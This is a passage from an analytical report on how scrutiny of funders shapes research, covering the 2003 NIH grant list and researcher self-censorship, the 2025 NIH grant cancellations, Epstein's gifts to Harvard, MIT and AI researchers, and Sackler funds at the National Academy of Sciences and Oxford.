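By 2003 the NIH was paying for many studies of sexual behavior, often because of HIV. That July Patrick Toomey, a Republican representative from Pennsylvania, proposed an amendment to take back the money for five NIH grants. Four of them were for research on sexual behavior, including a study of aging men and a study of how mood affects sexual risk-taking. Toomey called them "much less worthy of taxpayer funding" than research on devastating diseases. The House rejected the amendment by two votes.

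In October, Republican members of Congress asked the NIH's director, Elias Zerhouni, to explain the medical benefit of ten grants, the original five and five more. The next day a committee staffer sent the agency the wrong document, a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers. The Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative Christian lobbying group, later said it had written the list. Republicans apologized and asked the NIH to ignore the list, but Zerhouni had every grant on it reviewed. In January 2004 he told Congress all the studies were scientifically sound, and every grant kept its funding.

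The effect of fear is easier to separate from the effect of lost money in this episode than in most controversies. The researchers had been threatened but had lost no funding, and the funder had taken their side.

In *The Chilling Effect*, the sociologist Kempner (2008) studied what the researchers did next. Kempner first interviewed 30 of them by telephone, for about an hour each, between October 2005 and June 2006, and then used the interviews to design an online survey. The survey went to all 162 people involved, and 82 (51 percent) answered.

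Seventy-one percent agreed that the controversy had created a chilling effect, and 55 percent thought the NIH had become less likely to fund research on sexual behavior. Yet only 34 percent thought their own chances of funding had suffered. Kempner argues that this was because they expected to stay fundable by censoring themselves.

The most common method, used by half of the respondents, was to remove "red flag" words such as "gay", "AIDS", "sex workers" and "needle-exchange" from the titles and abstracts of later applications. One wrote, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". Most of them assumed that the coalition had built its list by searching the NIH's public grants database for keywords, and that leaving such words out would keep them off the next list. NIH staff often recommended these changes, even while the agency was defending the research in public.

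Most researchers considered this relabeling cosmetic. But one interviewee admitted that following the staff's advice could amount to "doing a different project", and about a quarter of respondents had clearly changed more than the wording. Seven percent reframed their studies. One gave up research on single people with minority sexual preferences and studied sexual health in monogamous, married heterosexual couples instead. Another added abstinence to a study despite believing it had "been shown to not work".

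More of them (17 percent) dropped studies or chose not to renew them. One team "kind of sat on" a proposal about men who have sex with men instead of revising it in response to reviewers' comments. Researchers also avoided studying abortion, condom use, childhood sexual abuse and adolescent sexual health.

Four respondents changed their careers. Two moved from posts where they had to raise their own salaries to jobs with guaranteed pay, one left the country, and one left academic research. A quarter of the respondents said they were more likely to look for money outside the NIH, but all but eight had already applied to it again. They said only federal grants were large enough for the studies they wanted to run. Because funding was concentrated, they had a strong reason to adapt to the NIH instead of leaving it.

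About 10 percent of the researchers said the attack had strengthened their commitment to finishing and publicizing their research, and several called their place on the list a badge of honor, but these researchers also censored themselves.

### How much Kempner's figures can support

Half of the people on the list did not answer the survey, and they may have differed from those who did. Some of the angriest researchers were probably eager to take part, while three people refused because they feared that someone would subpoena the data. The table gives a lower limit by assuming that none of the 80 who did not answer had changed anything.

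| Reported response | Share of the 82 who answered | Share of all 162 if nobody else did it |
|---|---|---|
| Removed "red flag" words | 51% | 26% |
| Reframed studies | 7% | 4% |
| Dropped studies or did not renew them | 17% | 9% |
| Became more likely to seek money outside the NIH | 25% | 13% |
| Changed career | 5% | 2% |

Even on that assumption, roughly one listed researcher in eleven gave up a study after an attack in which nobody lost funding. That share is small, but these researchers had tenure or a good record of winning grants. The survey left out graduate students, junior researchers and everyone working on similar subjects who was not on the list. People with less security might well have been more cautious.

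The harder problem is that the study cannot show that the controversy caused the self-censorship, as Kempner accepts. It had no control group, such as HIV researchers whom the coalition had not listed, and it relied on people's memories of decisions two or three years old. Kempner counted only the changes that people blamed on the controversy, but researchers always shape their proposals to suit funders and may have made some of those changes anyway. The Bush administration was also restricting work with sex workers abroad at the time, which may have caused some of the fear.

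We can't check such reports by simply counting the grants on sexual behavior before and after 2003, because researchers had relabeled their work by deleting the words we would search for.

### Avoiding topics in 2025

Ithaka S+R, a nonprofit research group that studies higher education, asked a similar question in a much larger survey in the autumn of 2025. By then 21 states had passed laws on teaching "divisive concepts", mostly to do with race and gender, or similar restrictions on universities. The group's report, *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers*, covers 4,003 responses from people at American universities and colleges.

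Twenty percent of all respondents, and 29 percent of those in the 21 states, had avoided certain research topics because of state laws or policies. Avoidance was most common in education and nursing, where the odds were more than twice those in social science, and least common in mathematics. These laws mainly restrict teaching, so when researchers avoid a topic because of them, it is often a chilling effect like the one at the CDC after 1996.

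Ithaka S+R emailed 225,663 addresses and got a response rate of 2.98 percent, far lower than Kempner's. The people who replied may have been unusually worried about politics, so the 20 percent figure is a poor estimate for American researchers as a whole. The differences between disciplines are somewhat more believable because they match the subjects that the laws target, although worried people in education may also have been the most likely to reply.

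Eight percent of the respondents said they had lost a federal grant in 2025, and 11 percent were looking for a job in another state, abroad or outside academia because of restrictions on their research. Federal agencies were now cutting grants themselves, which Zerhouni's NIH had not done in 2003.

### The cancellations of 2025

In 2025, the NIH and the National Science Foundation together cancelled or suspended 7,840 grants they had already awarded, according to Ithaka S+R. A former senior NIH employee told Nature that the agency had previously ended grants early only for gross misconduct, poor performance or fraud.

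The cuts began with research on LGBTQ+ health and soon reached studies of why people refuse vaccines, as Michigan Public's *NIH cuts funding for vaccine-hesitancy research. mRNA research may be next* (2025) described. They later spread to climate and misinformation research. By early April the NIH had cancelled about 770 grants. Nature's analysis in Scientific American's *The Science Fields and State Hit Hardest by Trump NIH Cuts* compared these grants with everything the agency funded on each topic in 2024.

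Around half of the projects on gender, on sexual minorities and on vaccine hesitancy had been cancelled. HIV research made up 29 percent of the cancelled grants, a larger share than any of these, but the field is so large that it lost only 3.4 percent of its grants. A field can recover from losing one grant in thirty, but losing half within two months is much more dangerous, because the people who would normally take in a colleague's students and staff are losing their own funding at the same time.

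The New York Times found the same concentration when it counted cancelled NIH grants in May. Of 669 grants, 323 concerned LGBTQ health, and those had been worth $806 million, according to HealthDay's *$800M in LGBTQ Health Research Funding Nixed by Trump Administration* (2025). One affected program, the Institute for Sexual and Gender Minority Health and Wellbeing at Northwestern University, had lost about $8.9 million by April, including funding for research that its director, Brian Mustanski, had led for two decades, according to Axios' *NIH halts key LGBTQ+ HIV studies, citing mission conflict* (2025).

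People at the start of their careers bore many of the losses. *Characterization of Research Grant Terminations* (2025), a letter in a medical journal, reports that training, fellowship and career development awards made up 20 percent of the terminated grants. Oliveira and colleagues (2026) counted 2,291 grants terminated from February to August in *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers' demographic groups*. CIDRAP's *Women, early-career investigators hit hardest by 2025 NIH grant cuts* reports that early-career researchers and women lost a disproportionate number of them.

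Relabeling also had limits during these cuts. The agencies' word lists included "diversity" and "underserved", so removing such words from an abstract may have saved some grants, though nobody has measured how many. Rewording could not help at Columbia University. The administration cancelled $400 million in funding there because, it said, the university had failed to protect Jewish students from harassment. Nature found 89 cancelled grants at Columbia that contained fewer than four of the flagged words. Emory University, which had the second-most cancellations, lost only three such grants. One Columbia project studied arsenic and uranium in drinking water. This was guilt by association in a strict sense, since the researchers' only connection to the dispute was their employer.

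### What came back

The NIH later restored most of the affected grants. By December 2025, Grant Witness, a tracking project run by researchers, had counted 5,484 terminated or frozen NIH grants, of which the agency had reinstated 3,372, or 61 percent. The remaining loss was $1.86 billion. Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025* puts the total for the NIH and the National Science Foundation together at more than 3,800 grants and about $3 billion. This is half of Ithaka S+R's count, probably because it leaves out grants already restored.

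In June 2025 a federal judge hearing a lawsuit over the grants ruled that some of the terminations amounted to discrimination, according to CIDRAP's *NIH grant terminations had outsized effect on minority researchers, data suggest*, and the NIH had to reinstate some of the grants. In October a lawyer for the researchers told the court that at least 50 grants were still missing, as The Chronicle of Higher Education's *Their NIH Grants Are Back. But Nothing Is Back to Normal* (2025) reported. One researcher was struggling to sort out a grant because the NIH employee listed as its administrator no longer worked there.

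Restored grants also run out eventually, and researchers who won their money back in 2025 will have to compete for far fewer awards when they try to renew their grants. The NIH supported over 2,700 fewer projects in fiscal year 2025, a cut of about 15 percent, according to a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In the first half of fiscal year 2026, it awarded fewer than half as many competitive grants as in the same months a year earlier, even though Congress had slightly raised its budget.

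## Jeffrey Epstein's gifts to science

Jeffrey Epstein mostly funded mathematics, physics, biology and computer science, subjects that few politicians or donors find offensive. His case therefore helps to show how a donor's disgrace affects research when the topic itself isn't stigmatized, as it was in gun research and sex research. Prosecutors first charged Epstein with a sex offense in 2006. In 2008 he pleaded guilty in Florida to two felonies, including procuring a minor for prostitution, and served 13 months in jail. Federal agents arrested him again in July 2019 on sex trafficking charges, and he died in custody that August.

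### What Epstein gave

Epstein gave Harvard $9,179,000 between 1998 and 2007, according to the university review that Bacow published in 2020. A $6.5 million gift in 2003 helped create the Program for Evolutionary Dynamics, which the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak directed. The other gifts typically ranged from $10,000 to $200,000.

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) received far less from Epstein. MIT hired the law firm Goodwin Procter to investigate, and its lawyers interviewed 59 people and collected more than 610,000 emails and other documents. *Report Concerning Jeffrey Epstein’s Interactions with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology* (Braceras, Chunias and Martin, 2020) counted ten gifts totaling $850,000, of which nine, totaling $750,000, came after his conviction.

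| Recipient | Years | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard, Program for Evolutionary Dynamics | 2003 | $6.5 million |
| Harvard, other faculty and programs | 1998–2007 | about $2.7 million |
| MIT, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky | 2002 | $100,000 |
| MIT, the physicist and engineer Seth Lloyd | 2012 and 2017 | $225,000 |
| MIT Media Lab, for its director to spend | 2013 | $100,000 |
| MIT Media Lab, the AI researcher Joscha Bach | 2013–2014 | $300,000 |
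| MIT Media Lab, the designer Neri Oxman | 2015 and 2017 | $125,000 |

Epstein also promised money that never came. The physicist Jim Peebles, who attended a 2006 conference that Epstein funded, told NPR that Epstein "liked to promise far more than he ever delivered" (*Epstein used his ties to Nobel laureate scientists*, republished by Michigan Public, 2026).

In return, Epstein got access to universities and their professors. In 2005, a Harvard psychologist whose work he had supported with $200,000 recommended him for a visiting fellowship but didn't mention the gifts in the paperwork. Harvard's reviewers concluded that he lacked the usual qualifications and had proposed studies he couldn't carry out. After his release from jail, Epstein visited the offices of Nowak's program more than 40 times between 2010 and 2018, mainly to talk to well-known academics. Nowak gave him an office and an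 access card.

### Harvard's refusal and MIT's compromise

Harvard stopped taking Epstein's money in 2008. There is no formal record of President Drew Faust's decision, and the university's reviewers found no written notice of it to Epstein or the professors he had funded, according to Harvard Magazine's *Martin Nowak Placed on Leave a Second Time*.

After Harvard began refusing Epstein's gifts, he kept a role in funding its research by acting as a broker for other donors. In a letter to Harvard's president, the Democratic congressman Raskin (2026) wrote that Epstein had facilitated $7 million in donations between 2011 and 2015 from Leon Black, the co-founder of the investment firm Apollo. That is more than the gift that launched Nowak's program. Raskin wrote that Harvard's fundraisers knew of Epstein's part and encouraged it. The university's own reviewers found only that the fundraisers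 knew and did nothing to discourage him. The donors Epstein introduced told the reviewers that they had made their own decisions and given their own money, and the reviewers found nothing to contradict them.

At MIT, Lloyd accepted two $50,000 gifts from Epstein in 2012 and deliberately did not tell the university about the donor's criminal record. According to MIT News' *MIT releases results of fact-finding on engagements with Jeffrey Epstein*, Epstein saw the gifts as a trial balloon. The next year, three vice presidents learned that Epstein was a convicted sex offender and wanted to support the Media Lab, an interdisciplinary laboratory for technology and design. They agreed to accept his money if the gifts stayed small and unpublicized, so that he couldn't use them to improve his reputation.

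Some of the people whom the Media Lab's director, Joi Ito, consulted told him that society gains when money from bad sources does good, and anonymity was supposed to deny Epstein any credit. But Epstein publicized his support anyway. Ito also hoped for larger gifts from Epstein and his rich acquaintances. Epstein visited the campus at least nine times from 2013 to 2017 without the administration's knowledge. The secrecy became a large part of the scandal because MIT appeared to have known that the gifts were shameful. In February 2019, after months of bad press about Epstein, the Media Lab finally turned down a $25,000 gift from him.

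### Resignations and a closure, 2019 to 2021

Ito resigned on September 7, 2019, after a New Yorker article described how he had concealed the source of the money. Hundreds of faculty, students and alumni had signed a petition supporting him. The article also alleged that MIT's donor database listed Epstein as "disqualified", and Physics World's *MIT Media Lab boss quits over Jeffrey Epstein links* repeated the claim. Goodwin Procter later found that MIT had never given Epstein that label, which in any case only meant that a donor was inactive or had lost interest. In January 2020 MIT placed Lloyd on paid leave.

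The Media Lab survived. It had received six gifts from Epstein in five years, averaging less than $90,000 each, and could easily do without them. Five faculty and senior staff ran the lab until a new director took over in 2021.

One of the lab's research groups, the Center for Civic Media, did close. It studied how people use media and technology in public life, and Epstein had earmarked none of his gifts for it. Its director, Ethan Zuckerman, announced in August 2019 that he would leave in protest at the lab's ties to Epstein. The center closed in 2020 because he refused to stay; neither a funder nor the university had decided to end it. Zuckerman moved to the University of Massachusetts Amherst, where he set up a new group to work on similar questions.

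Harvard placed Nowak on paid leave in May 2020, on the day it published its review, The Harvard Crimson reported at the time, though Harvard Magazine dates the leave to 2021. Harvard then closed his program, a decision that Claudine Gay, then dean of the Faculty of Arts and Sciences, announced in March 2021. Nowak kept his professorship, but for two years he could not lead a new grant, take on postdocs or graduate students, or advise undergraduate theses, according to Harvard Magazine's *Martin Nowak Sanctioned for Jeffrey Epstein Involvement*.

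The cause of this closure is unusually clear. Gay's stated reason was that Nowak had broken university rules on professional conduct, campus access and endorsements. Losing Epstein as a donor did not close the program, which ran for another 13 years after Harvard began refusing his gifts in 2008. It might well still exist if Nowak had spent Epstein's money but kept him off campus.

Harvard gave away only the $200,937 it had not yet spent, about 2 percent of Epstein's gifts to it, and divided the money between two charities that support victims of trafficking. MIT promised to give $850,000, the full amount it had received, to charities for survivors of sexual abuse.

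### What happened to evolutionary dynamics

Evolutionary dynamics is the mathematical study of how populations change when some types reproduce faster than others. In its simplest models, a type becomes more common if it reproduces faster than average and rarer if it reproduces more slowly. Nowak's program used such models to study how cooperation evolves, how life began and how biological networks work.

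The program had trained researchers who left Harvard years before it closed. Corina Tarnita, a former doctoral student of Nowak's, is now a professor at Princeton. Arne Traulsen, an early postdoc in the program, directs the theoretical biology department at a Max Planck institute in Plön, Germany. By 2021 the field no longer depended on the program, and Nowak could still publish and teach.

Nowak's group is more likely to have suffered than his field as a whole. A two-year ban on new students and postdocs resembles the funding gaps that Tham and colleagues studied, which did most of their damage to junior people. The ban may have done less harm than those gaps, because Nowak's existing students could continue with a second adviser. Harvard lifted the restrictions in 2023, but by then a lab with normal postdoc turnover would have lost many of its people.

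It is harder to tell whether the whole field shrank. Neither university's review examined citations or later grants, because the reviewers' job was to find out who had taken money from Epstein, who knew, and how he got access to the campuses. One could count papers on evolutionary dynamics each year as a share of all papers in mathematical biology, as Chien and colleagues did for gun research. One could also compare how often the program's older papers and similar papers from other groups were cited before and after 2019. Either method would have to allow for the pandemic, which drew many mathematical biologists into epidemiology just as Harvard was deciding what to do about Nowak.

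Epstein may also have influenced what the program studied. Emails released in 2026 show him suggesting research topics to Nowak and Tarnita, including "prelife" and "commercial evolution", according to the Chinese broadcaster CGTN, which summarized an investigation by the journal Nature. In 2010 Nowak showed him the proofs of a paper that Nature had accepted, and Epstein gave advice on handling criticism of it. The mathematician Jesse Kass, who earned his doctorate at Harvard, told Nature that this kind of involvement by a funder was "unheard of". The emails don't show how many of Epstein's suggestions changed the research. If some did, the program's choice of questions partly reflected his interests, and a decline in work on those questions after he left would not necessarily be a loss to science.

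### The files of 2026

On January 30, 2026, the US Justice Department released roughly three million pages of documents about Epstein, including years of his correspondence with scientists.

Appearing in these files is not evidence of wrongdoing. Epstein wrote to many people, and the people who wrote to him mentioned others. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia, is named twice, both times in a general list of scientists, and nothing suggests that he dealt with Epstein. Nowak's name appears more than 8,000 times, which shows a long and close relationship, but nobody has accused him of a crime.

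Many universities nevertheless reacted within weeks. Harvard put Nowak on leave again in February. The economist Lawrence Summers, a former Harvard president who had corresponded with Epstein as late as 2019, announced that he would retire at the end of the academic year. At Columbia, the Nobel laureate Richard Axel stepped down as co-director of a neuroscience institute, and Yale stopped the computer scientist David Gelernter from teaching while it reviewed his conduct. MIT's president, Sally Kornbluth, however, told the student newspaper The Tech (2026) that the university was "waiting and seeing" and was not running its own investigation.

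In 2019 Harvard and MIT commissioned reviews that took months, and they disciplined Nowak and Lloyd only once they had the findings. In 2026 several universities acted first and investigated afterwards. Some of the people involved had faced scrutiny before. Ito, who lost his job in 2019, published another expression of regret in March and pointed out that Goodwin Procter had already examined his conduct (Ito, 2026).

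Most of the consequences fell on individuals. A reporter said in KVCR's *The president of Bard College and a Yale University professor* (2026) that universities "have largely remained intact". Axel's institute and Gelernter's department continued without them in those roles. But in a field where a program depends on one well-known person, removing that person can end the program.

Epstein gave $250,000 to the Origins Project, which his friend, the physicist Lawrence Krauss, ran at Arizona State University. Krauss retired in 2019, the year of the MIT scandal, amid allegations of sexual misconduct, which he has denied. Only the date links his retirement to Epstein's disgrace, so this report doesn't count it as a result.

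### The consciousness conference in Arizona

The University of Arizona cancelled the 2026 meeting of The Science of Consciousness, which was due to open on April 6. The conference began in Tucson in 1994 and brings together neuroscientists, philosophers, physicists and others to discuss topics that include machine consciousness. The university's notice gave no specific reason, but the organizer, the anesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff, wrote that the Epstein files mentioned several speakers and organizers, including himself, according to The College Fix's *U. Arizona cancels major conference after speakers named in Epstein files*. Hameroff apologized for having taken money from Epstein in 2017.

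An Epstein foundation gave $50,000 to the 2017 conference, and KJZZ's *University Of Arizona Accepted Funds From Company Connected To Jeffrey Epstein* (2019) reported the gift days after Epstein's arrest. The conference series then continued for more than six years. The university cancelled only when the files brought new attention to the people involved, so the gift alone cannot explain the decision.

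The cancellation was a fairly clear case of guilt by association for everyone else on the program. Most people who planned to attend had no reason to know Epstein, and they lost their meeting because of who else would be there. Quillette's *The Price of the Epstein Frenzy* (2026) extends this complaint to the whole affair, arguing that the press now treats any link to Epstein as a stain, even for people who didn't know about his crimes. Its author has a personal interest in the argument because he organized a cosmology conference that Epstein helped to fund. The argument fits the Arizona conference much better than it fits Nowak, whom Harvard punished for specific things he did after Epstein's conviction.

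University of Arizona's *The Science of Consciousness* shows that the organizers soon announced a "relaunch" in San Diego for October 11–16 and invited researchers to submit abstracts. IONS's *The Science of Consciousness 2026* describes the event as moving "under a different name", although the new name only adds the year. IONS, the Institute of Noetic Sciences, is best known for studying psychic phenomena and was a gold sponsor of the San Diego meeting. The research question and much of the community therefore outlasted the cancellation, though the meeting was delayed six months and changed venue. Respectable sponsors may stay away from a conference with this history and fringe sponsors may replace them, which would gradually change what its speakers discuss. Comparing the sponsors and programs from before and after 2026 would show whether this has happened.

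### Duke's Center for Advanced Hindsight

Days after the January release, Duke University announced that it would close the Center for Advanced Hindsight, which applied behavioral science to decisions about money and health. Its founder, the behavioral economist Dan Ariely, is among the academics named in the files. Duke may have closed the center because of Epstein, but these facts alone don't establish that.

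Duke gave a different explanation. In *Evaluation of Interdisciplinary Research Centers Results in Sunsetting of Three Units*, the provost's office described a review that began in late spring 2025. A faculty committee spent that summer and fall assessing 27 centers on their engagement with faculty and students, fit with the university's priorities, research quality, long-term prospects and administrative demands. Duke decided to close three. The other two were a unit that studied the biology and demography of aging and a national program on healthy eating.

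Several facts favor Duke's account. The committee did its work before the Justice Department released the files. The two other closures had no apparent connection to Epstein, and the center for aging research had won a major grant from the National Institutes of Health, so a center at Duke could close without a scandal or a shortage of money. The coincidence is also not very unlikely. If the committee had chosen three of the 27 centers at random, each would have had a one in nine chance of closing.

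The timetable does not rule out Epstein's influence. In late 2025 Congress had passed the law requiring the release, and universities knew that more names were coming. The review ended before the announcement, so the final decision could have come before or after January 30. A committee asked to judge a center's long-term prospects might reasonably count a controversial founder against it. Ariely was already controversial for a different reason. In 2021 a journal retracted a paper on honesty that he had co-written, because someone had fabricated data in it. Ariely denied fabricating it.

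Duke's announcement does not include the committee's scores or the date of its recommendation. If the committee recommended in the fall of 2025 that the center close, Duke's explanation is almost certainly right. A good score followed by a closure in February would suggest that the files led to the decision. Without that information, the review is the better explanation, and the center shouldn't count as a program that Epstein's disgrace destroyed.

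The closure need not end the research either. The healthy eating program will stay open until its funding runs out in 2027, and it is looking for money to continue outside Duke. Behavioral economists at many universities study saving and debt, as the center's Common Cents Lab did, and can take up the lab's questions.

### Epstein and AI researchers

Epstein took an interest in AI long before it attracted large donors. In 2002 he gave $100,000 to support Minsky's research, and the two organized a conference on AI that year. Epstein also funded a conference that Minsky organized in 2011 on future disasters from population growth and new technology. In a 2017 text message, Epstein boasted that he had funded Minsky for 20 years. Goodwin Procter found only the 2002 gift to Minsky through MIT, so any other support did not go through the university.

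Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term "artificial general intelligence", also took Epstein's money. He said in a February 2026 video that he had known Epstein for about 17 years and accepted "bits and pieces of research funding", according to Fancy Comma's *Science in the Epstein files* (2026). Goertzel acknowledged playing a small part in Epstein's effort to clean up his reputation, but said he had not known about the crimes.

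Joscha Bach's case is the clearest example of how one donor can create a research position. Epstein introduced Bach, a German researcher who works on models of the mind, to Ito in 2013. He then gave the Media Lab $300,000 for Bach's research, 40 percent of what he gave MIT after his conviction. Braceras and colleagues found that the lab hired Bach in large part because Epstein was subsidizing the cost. Bach declined to speak to them.

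Bach's work continued after Epstein's money ended. *Outside the system* (Byline Times, 2025), a critical account of his links to Epstein, reports that he later worked with the AI Foundation, Intel Labs and Liquid AI, an MIT spin-off. In September 2026 he co-hosted CIMC's *Computational Consciousness*, a Berlin meeting on machine consciousness, a subject close to digital minds research. By then AI companies and private institutes had far more money for such work than Epstein had offered in 2013. A researcher on a subject with fewer funders might not have recovered so well.

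Epstein's money also reached the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organizations working on AI alignment. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky says that in 2009 the institute was the fiscal sponsor of an open-source software project, lending it charitable status so that donations would be tax-deductible. Epstein gave the project $50,000, and Yudkowsky says nobody at the institute noticed the name. The project was probably OpenCog, Goertzel's attempt to build a general AI, which the institute was sponsoring at the time.

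Epstein approached MIRI again in 2016, during a fundraising drive. Yudkowsky recalled a call in which he tried to explain the alignment problem and Epstein did not seem to follow it. Colleagues told him that Epstein then offered $300,000 and that MIRI declined it after looking into Epstein's background. Yudkowsky is an interested party, and he was describing events nearly a decade old.

An obvious criticism is that MIRI should never have got as far as an offer, since Epstein's conviction was eight years old and easy to find. In the NPR story that Michigan Public republished, Woit said that any scientist considering a large donation would do some basic research and "quickly find out" about the conviction. Yudkowsky's answer is that checking every possible donor would take too much of a small charity's time, so it makes sense to wait until someone offers serious money. That policy is reasonable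 for avoiding bad gifts, but it does less to prevent embarrassing meetings, and in 2026 people often got into trouble over meetings and emails.

If Yudkowsky's account is right, MIRI turned down $300,000 from Epstein. The Media Lab accepted more than that and lost its director. MIRI's refusal is another case of a recipient breaking with a donor. Nothing in this case suggests that Epstein's money, or MIRI's refusal of it, changed the direction of alignment research.

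### Stricter checks on donors

The scandal may affect future research mainly through the rules universities adopt. After its 2020 report, MIT added a review by senior officials before it accepts any sizable gift, and Harvard began writing clearer policies on which donors it would refuse.

In *How Jeffrey Epstein exploited colleges’ ‘tremendous drive to acquire money’*, Brian Herman (2026), a former vice president for research at the University of Minnesota, explains that a professor can ask a donor for $5,000 toward a conference without involving anyone else. He predicts that universities may start checking donors more thoroughly whatever the size of the gift, and recommends that they tell faculty not to approach donors directly on the university's behalf.

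Individual donors and other minor sources supply only about 3 percent of university research money by Herman's figures, so the new rules would barely affect most laboratories. They would matter more to researchers whose ideas don't match what their university is raising money for. Herman mentions that such researchers sometimes look for their own donors, and expects that universities will have to watch this more closely. These researchers may have no other source of support. A physicist with a federal grant can wait three months for a compliance office to check a donor, but someone with an unpopular theory and a single offer of $50,000 may lose the offer. Stricter checks could therefore select against unusual research, even if every donor they delay turns out to be respectable.

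## Sackler money in universities and academies

The Sackler family's gifts mostly paid for research on subjects unrelated to painkillers, such as archaeology, autism and consciousness, but critics objected to where the money came from. In 2020 the family's company, Purdue Pharma, agreed to an $8.3 billion settlement with the US Justice Department and admitted that it had enabled the supply of drugs for no medical purpose, according to Roar News' *KCL Severs Ties with Billionaire Opioid Family*. PBS's *Judge formally approves opioid settlement for Purdue Pharma* (2025) reported that a judge had approved a bankruptcy plan under which the company's owners will pay up to $7 billion. PBS linked 900,000 American deaths since 1999 to the opioid crisis, although many drugs besides Purdue's OxyContin contributed to them.

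Like the London museums, the universities and academies that broke with the family did so by their own choice, but in very different ways.

### The National Academy of Sciences

The National Academy of Sciences is a society of elected scientists that has advised the US government since 1863. Between 2000 and 2017 it accepted about $19 million from the Sackler family and put it into four endowment funds. Its *Report of the Treasurer* (2024) lists the funds' purposes and values.

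| Sackler fund | Purpose | Given | Value at end of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence Research Prize | A prize for work that combines several sciences | $10.0 million | $14.9 million |
| Colloquia | Symposia on fast-moving scientific fields | $5.0 million | $9.3 million |
| Science Fund | Studies in biology and biomedical science | $2.0 million | $4.1 million |
| USA–UK Scientific Forum | Meetings of American and British scientists | $2.0 million | $3.1 million |

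In October 2017 two members, the social scientist Robert Hauser and the economist Angus Deaton, urged the Academy to dissociate itself from the Sacklers. A senior official replied within four minutes that the governing council had discussed the issue that summer. Hauser recalled being told that the issue required no new action, according to *National Academies members demand answers about Sacklers donations*, Artdaily's reprint of a New York Times article.

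The council froze the funds in 2019, and they sat unused for about five years. The Academy's investments as a whole paid out about 3 percent of their value in 2023. At that rate, the frozen funds would have supplied roughly $1 million a year for science. After the Times drew attention to the gifts in April 2023, more than 75 members of the National Academies, the larger organization that includes the Academy, signed a letter asking why it had not returned or repurposed the money.

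In April 2024 the National Academy of Sciences asked the Superior Court of the District of Columbia for permission to remove the Sackler name and merge the four funds into one. Its stated reason, in *NAS Seeks Court's Relief to Rename and Repurpose Sackler Funds* (2024), was that the name's "notoriety" had made it impossible to carry out the funds' original purposes. The merged fund would support evidence-based responses to social crises, including work on scientific misinformation and the unintended effects of new technology. It's unclear whether the court has agreed, and the Academy does not appear to have announced a ruling.

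### Changing the terms of a gift

A charity generally cannot change the purpose of a restricted gift on its own. The treasurer's report indicates that all four Sackler funds were restricted by the donor in perpetuity, since it puts an asterisk beside every fund without such a restriction and none of the four has one.

The traditional way around such a restriction is the legal doctrine of *cy pres*, from the Norman French for "as near as possible". A judge may alter the terms of a charitable gift if its original purpose has become impossible or impractical, as long as the new purpose stays close to what the donor wanted. In *In re* (Chutkan, 2021), a federal court in Washington applied the doctrine to a 101-year-old agreement involving the Smithsonian Institution. The case had been open since 2017, so the process can be slow.

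The Academy does not name the doctrine in its announcement, but it covers both points by calling the old purposes impossible and the new ones consistent with the donors' charitable intentions.

The Academy has a strong case for dropping the name, since many scientists would hesitate to accept a Sackler prize today, but a weaker one for changing what the money is for, because it could award the same prize and hold the same symposia under other names. If the court grants the whole request, the Academy will keep the money but spend it on social problems rather than on basic biology and prizes for interdisciplinary work, which would be a small selection effect.

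The petition also treats the family as a single donor. The money for the colloquia came from Jillian Sackler, whose husband Arthur died years before OxyContin reached the market, so the main problem with that fund is the Sackler name.

### Did the gifts influence advice on opioids?

Some critics worried more about the influence the money might already have had than about science losing it. The National Academies advised the government on pain and opioids while the Academy was accepting Sackler gifts. Lisa Bero, a research ethics specialist at the University of Colorado, said this would count as a conflict of interest "under almost any conflict-of-interest policy I've ever seen", according to The New York Times' *Sacklers Gave Millions to Institution That Advises Opioid Policy* (2023).

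The main example is a 2011 report, *Relieving Pain in America*, which estimated that 100 million American adults had chronic pain. Drug companies used the figure to encourage doctors to prescribe opioids, and Purdue's lawyers cited the report when answering a Senate inquiry. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later put the number between 17 and 52 million. Two members of the panel behind the report had significant financial ties to Purdue. Senator Ron Wyden singled out a second opioid panel, formed in 2016, because some members had links to Purdue. That panel went ahead only after the National Academies replaced four of its members.

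The National Academy of Sciences replied in its *Statement on New York Times Article Regarding Sackler Family Donations to NAS* (2023) that it had never spent Sackler money on an advisory study about opioids and had listed the gifts in its annual reports. Its sister body, the National Academy of Medicine (2023), added that the National Institutes of Health had paid for the whole 2011 study. It said that all 19 panel members had met the conflict-of-interest rules of the time, and that two economists had calculated the 100 million figure from a national survey. It also said that the Sacklers had given to a separate academy and never to the National Academy of Medicine.

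That last defense doesn't work well for the 2011 report because the Institute of Medicine, which produced it, was then part of the National Academy of Sciences, as the National Academy of Medicine acknowledges. Disclosure in a treasurer's report is also a limited safeguard. Steinbrook (2023), writing for the consumer group Public Citizen, observed that the donations were no secret but few people knew about them before the Times article.

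The dates are more favorable to the Academy, because $10 million of the roughly $14 million it received from the Sacklers connected with Purdue came in 2015, four years after the report. The panelists' own ties to Purdue were a more direct route for influence, and freezing an endowment doesn't address them. The National Academies tightened their conflict rules in 2021 and now exclude anyone with a financial conflict unless the conflict is unavoidable. None of the evidence shows that a Sackler gift changed a finding. But a body that advises on opioids has a stronger reason to avoid this family's money than a university library does, which may be why the Academy stopped spending it and Oxford didn't.

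### Oxford keeps the money

Oxford received more than £10 million from the family's British trusts, starting in 1991. Some of it helped build the Sackler Library for art history, classics and archaeology. A Financial Times investigation revealed that the university kept its ties with the family well after the museums had cut theirs. After staff and students complained, the new vice-chancellor, Irene Tracey, oversaw a review.

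In May 2023 the University of Oxford decided to remove the Sackler name from six buildings, spaces and staff posts. These included three research positions at the Ashmolean Museum, as Seymour (2023) reported in *After close ties revealed, University of Oxford drops Sackler name from museum*. The name remains on the museum's donor board and on an arch, as a historical record. Oxford kept all the donations "for their intended educational purposes" and said it had received none from the family since 2019.

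Oxford lost almost nothing by the decision, and its scholars could keep the same posts and library. Critics could reasonably say it made little difference to anyone else. Tufts and Brown went further and moved some of their Sackler money into preventing and treating addiction, which did more for people harmed by opioids but left less for the original purposes.

### King's College London

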